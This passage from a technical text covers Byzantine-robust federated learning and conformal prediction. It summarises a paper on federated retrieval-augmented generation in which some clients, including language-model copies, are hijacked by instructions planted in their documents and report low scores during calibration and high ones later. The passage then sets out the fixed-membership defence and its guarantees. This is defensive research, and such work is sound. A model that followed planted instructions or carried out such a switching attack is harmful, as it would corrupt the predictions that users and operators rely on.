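| ALIE (changes within the normal variation of honest updates) | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Reversed updates, 40% of clients malicious | 0.53 | training failed | 0.50 |

Against Gaussian noise, taking the median produced intervals about a quarter as wide as those from partial sharing. Under ALIE, partial sharing produced wider intervals than plain full sharing did. However, it prevented the reversed updates from ruining the model. Its most dependable benefit is that it cuts the model data sent by 80%.

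In these experiments, the filter detected more malicious clients with more bins under the noise attack on the superconductor data. It caught 72% to 74% of them with 25 bins and about 97% or more with 100. Coverage hardly changed (90.7% and 90.1%), because noise that the filter misses moves the threshold only slightly. When the server did not know the number of malicious clients, a rule that removes outliers removed all 20 malicious clients on the synthetic data and about one honest client per run.

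### Clients that switch behaviour between calibration and use

In the systems described so far, malicious clients can affect a prediction set only through the shared model and the threshold. *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (Dubey, Guha and Huo, 2026) considers a system in which clients also score the candidate answers to every new question. Each client searches its own documents to score the answers, and a central hub averages the scores. A client may become malicious because someone has planted instructions in its documents.

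This makes a switching attack possible, in which clients report low scores during calibration and high ones later. Suppose two of 16 clients are malicious and the honest clients' averages give a threshold of 0.40. If the two report 0 throughout calibration, the hub's threshold falls to 0.35. If they then report 1 for a correct answer, the hub keeps that answer only if the honest clients' average is at most 0.26. If they had behaved the same way in both phases, calibration and test scores would have remained exchangeable and coverage would not have fallen.

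The defence uses the fact that the same clients are honest in both phases. The hub sends all $K$ clients the same $n$ calibration questions and declares a limit $A$ on how many clients may be malicious. Any group $G$ of at least $K - A$ clients could then be the honest one. Let $T(G)$ be the usual conformal threshold computed from the group's average scores on the calibration questions, and $w(G, y)$ its average score for answer $y$ to the new question. Ignoring rounding errors in the reports, the prediction set is

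$$C = \{\, y : w(G, y) \le T(G) \ \text{ for some } G \text{ with } |G| \ge K - A \,\}.$$

If at most $A$ clients are malicious and the clean examples are exchangeable, then whatever those clients report,

$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; \frac{\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil}{n+1} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha .$$

The honest clients form one of the groups, and the rank argument applies to their average scores. An answer that this group accepts therefore stays in the set even if every other group rejects it. The hub does not need to identify the honest clients, so the proof requires only $A < K$, not an honest majority.

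Malicious clients can still enlarge the sets, but only to a limited extent. With 16 clients, $A = 2$ and scores between 0 and 1, every answer in the set has an honest average at most 0.29 above the honest threshold.

Dubey and colleagues also give a lower bound on coverage for clients that fail at random. If $\varepsilon_A$ is the probability that more than $A$ clients fail, coverage is at least $(1-\alpha)(1-\varepsilon_A)$. For 16 clients that each fail independently with probability 5%, and $\alpha = 0.1$, the bound is about 86% with $A = 2$ and 89.9% with $A = 4$.

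Another theorem shows that no rule using only the reports and $A$ can return a smaller set without the risk of excluding an answer that the honest clients' own prediction set would include. Rules that guarantee only average coverage can return smaller sets, and one that combines p-values from the individual clients did so under some attacks.

Using the same group in both phases matters. In one of the paper's examples, the new question is which material conducts electricity. The 14 honest clients score every correct calibration answer 0, and score "copper" 0 and "wood" 0.1. The two malicious clients report 0.8 during calibration and 0.9 for every answer to the new question. A rule that allowed different groups in the two phases could take its threshold from a group that includes both malicious clients, $1.6/14 \approx 0.114$, and its score for "wood" from the honest group, 0.1. It would then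 keep "wood". The fixed-membership rule drops "wood" because every group scores it 0.1 above that group's own threshold.

In simulations, raising $A$ from two to six added about a fifth of an answer per question, while the same change added about one answer under a looser rule. Under a switching attack, five of seven common ways of combining scores, including the plain average, missed the 90% target, one of them by more than 30 percentage points.

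Dubey and colleagues also used 16 copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, as clients and hijacked some of them with planted instructions. The fixed-membership rule reached its target. Excluding the two copies that had made the most errors on other questions gave smaller sets, but in two thirds of the runs also dropped answers that the honest copies supported.

The number of groups limits the method to small federations or small values of $A$. There are 137 groups for 16 clients with $A = 2$, and 43,745 for 64 clients with $A = 3$. All clients must also score the same labelled questions, so the method does not suit hospitals that can calibrate only on their own patients.
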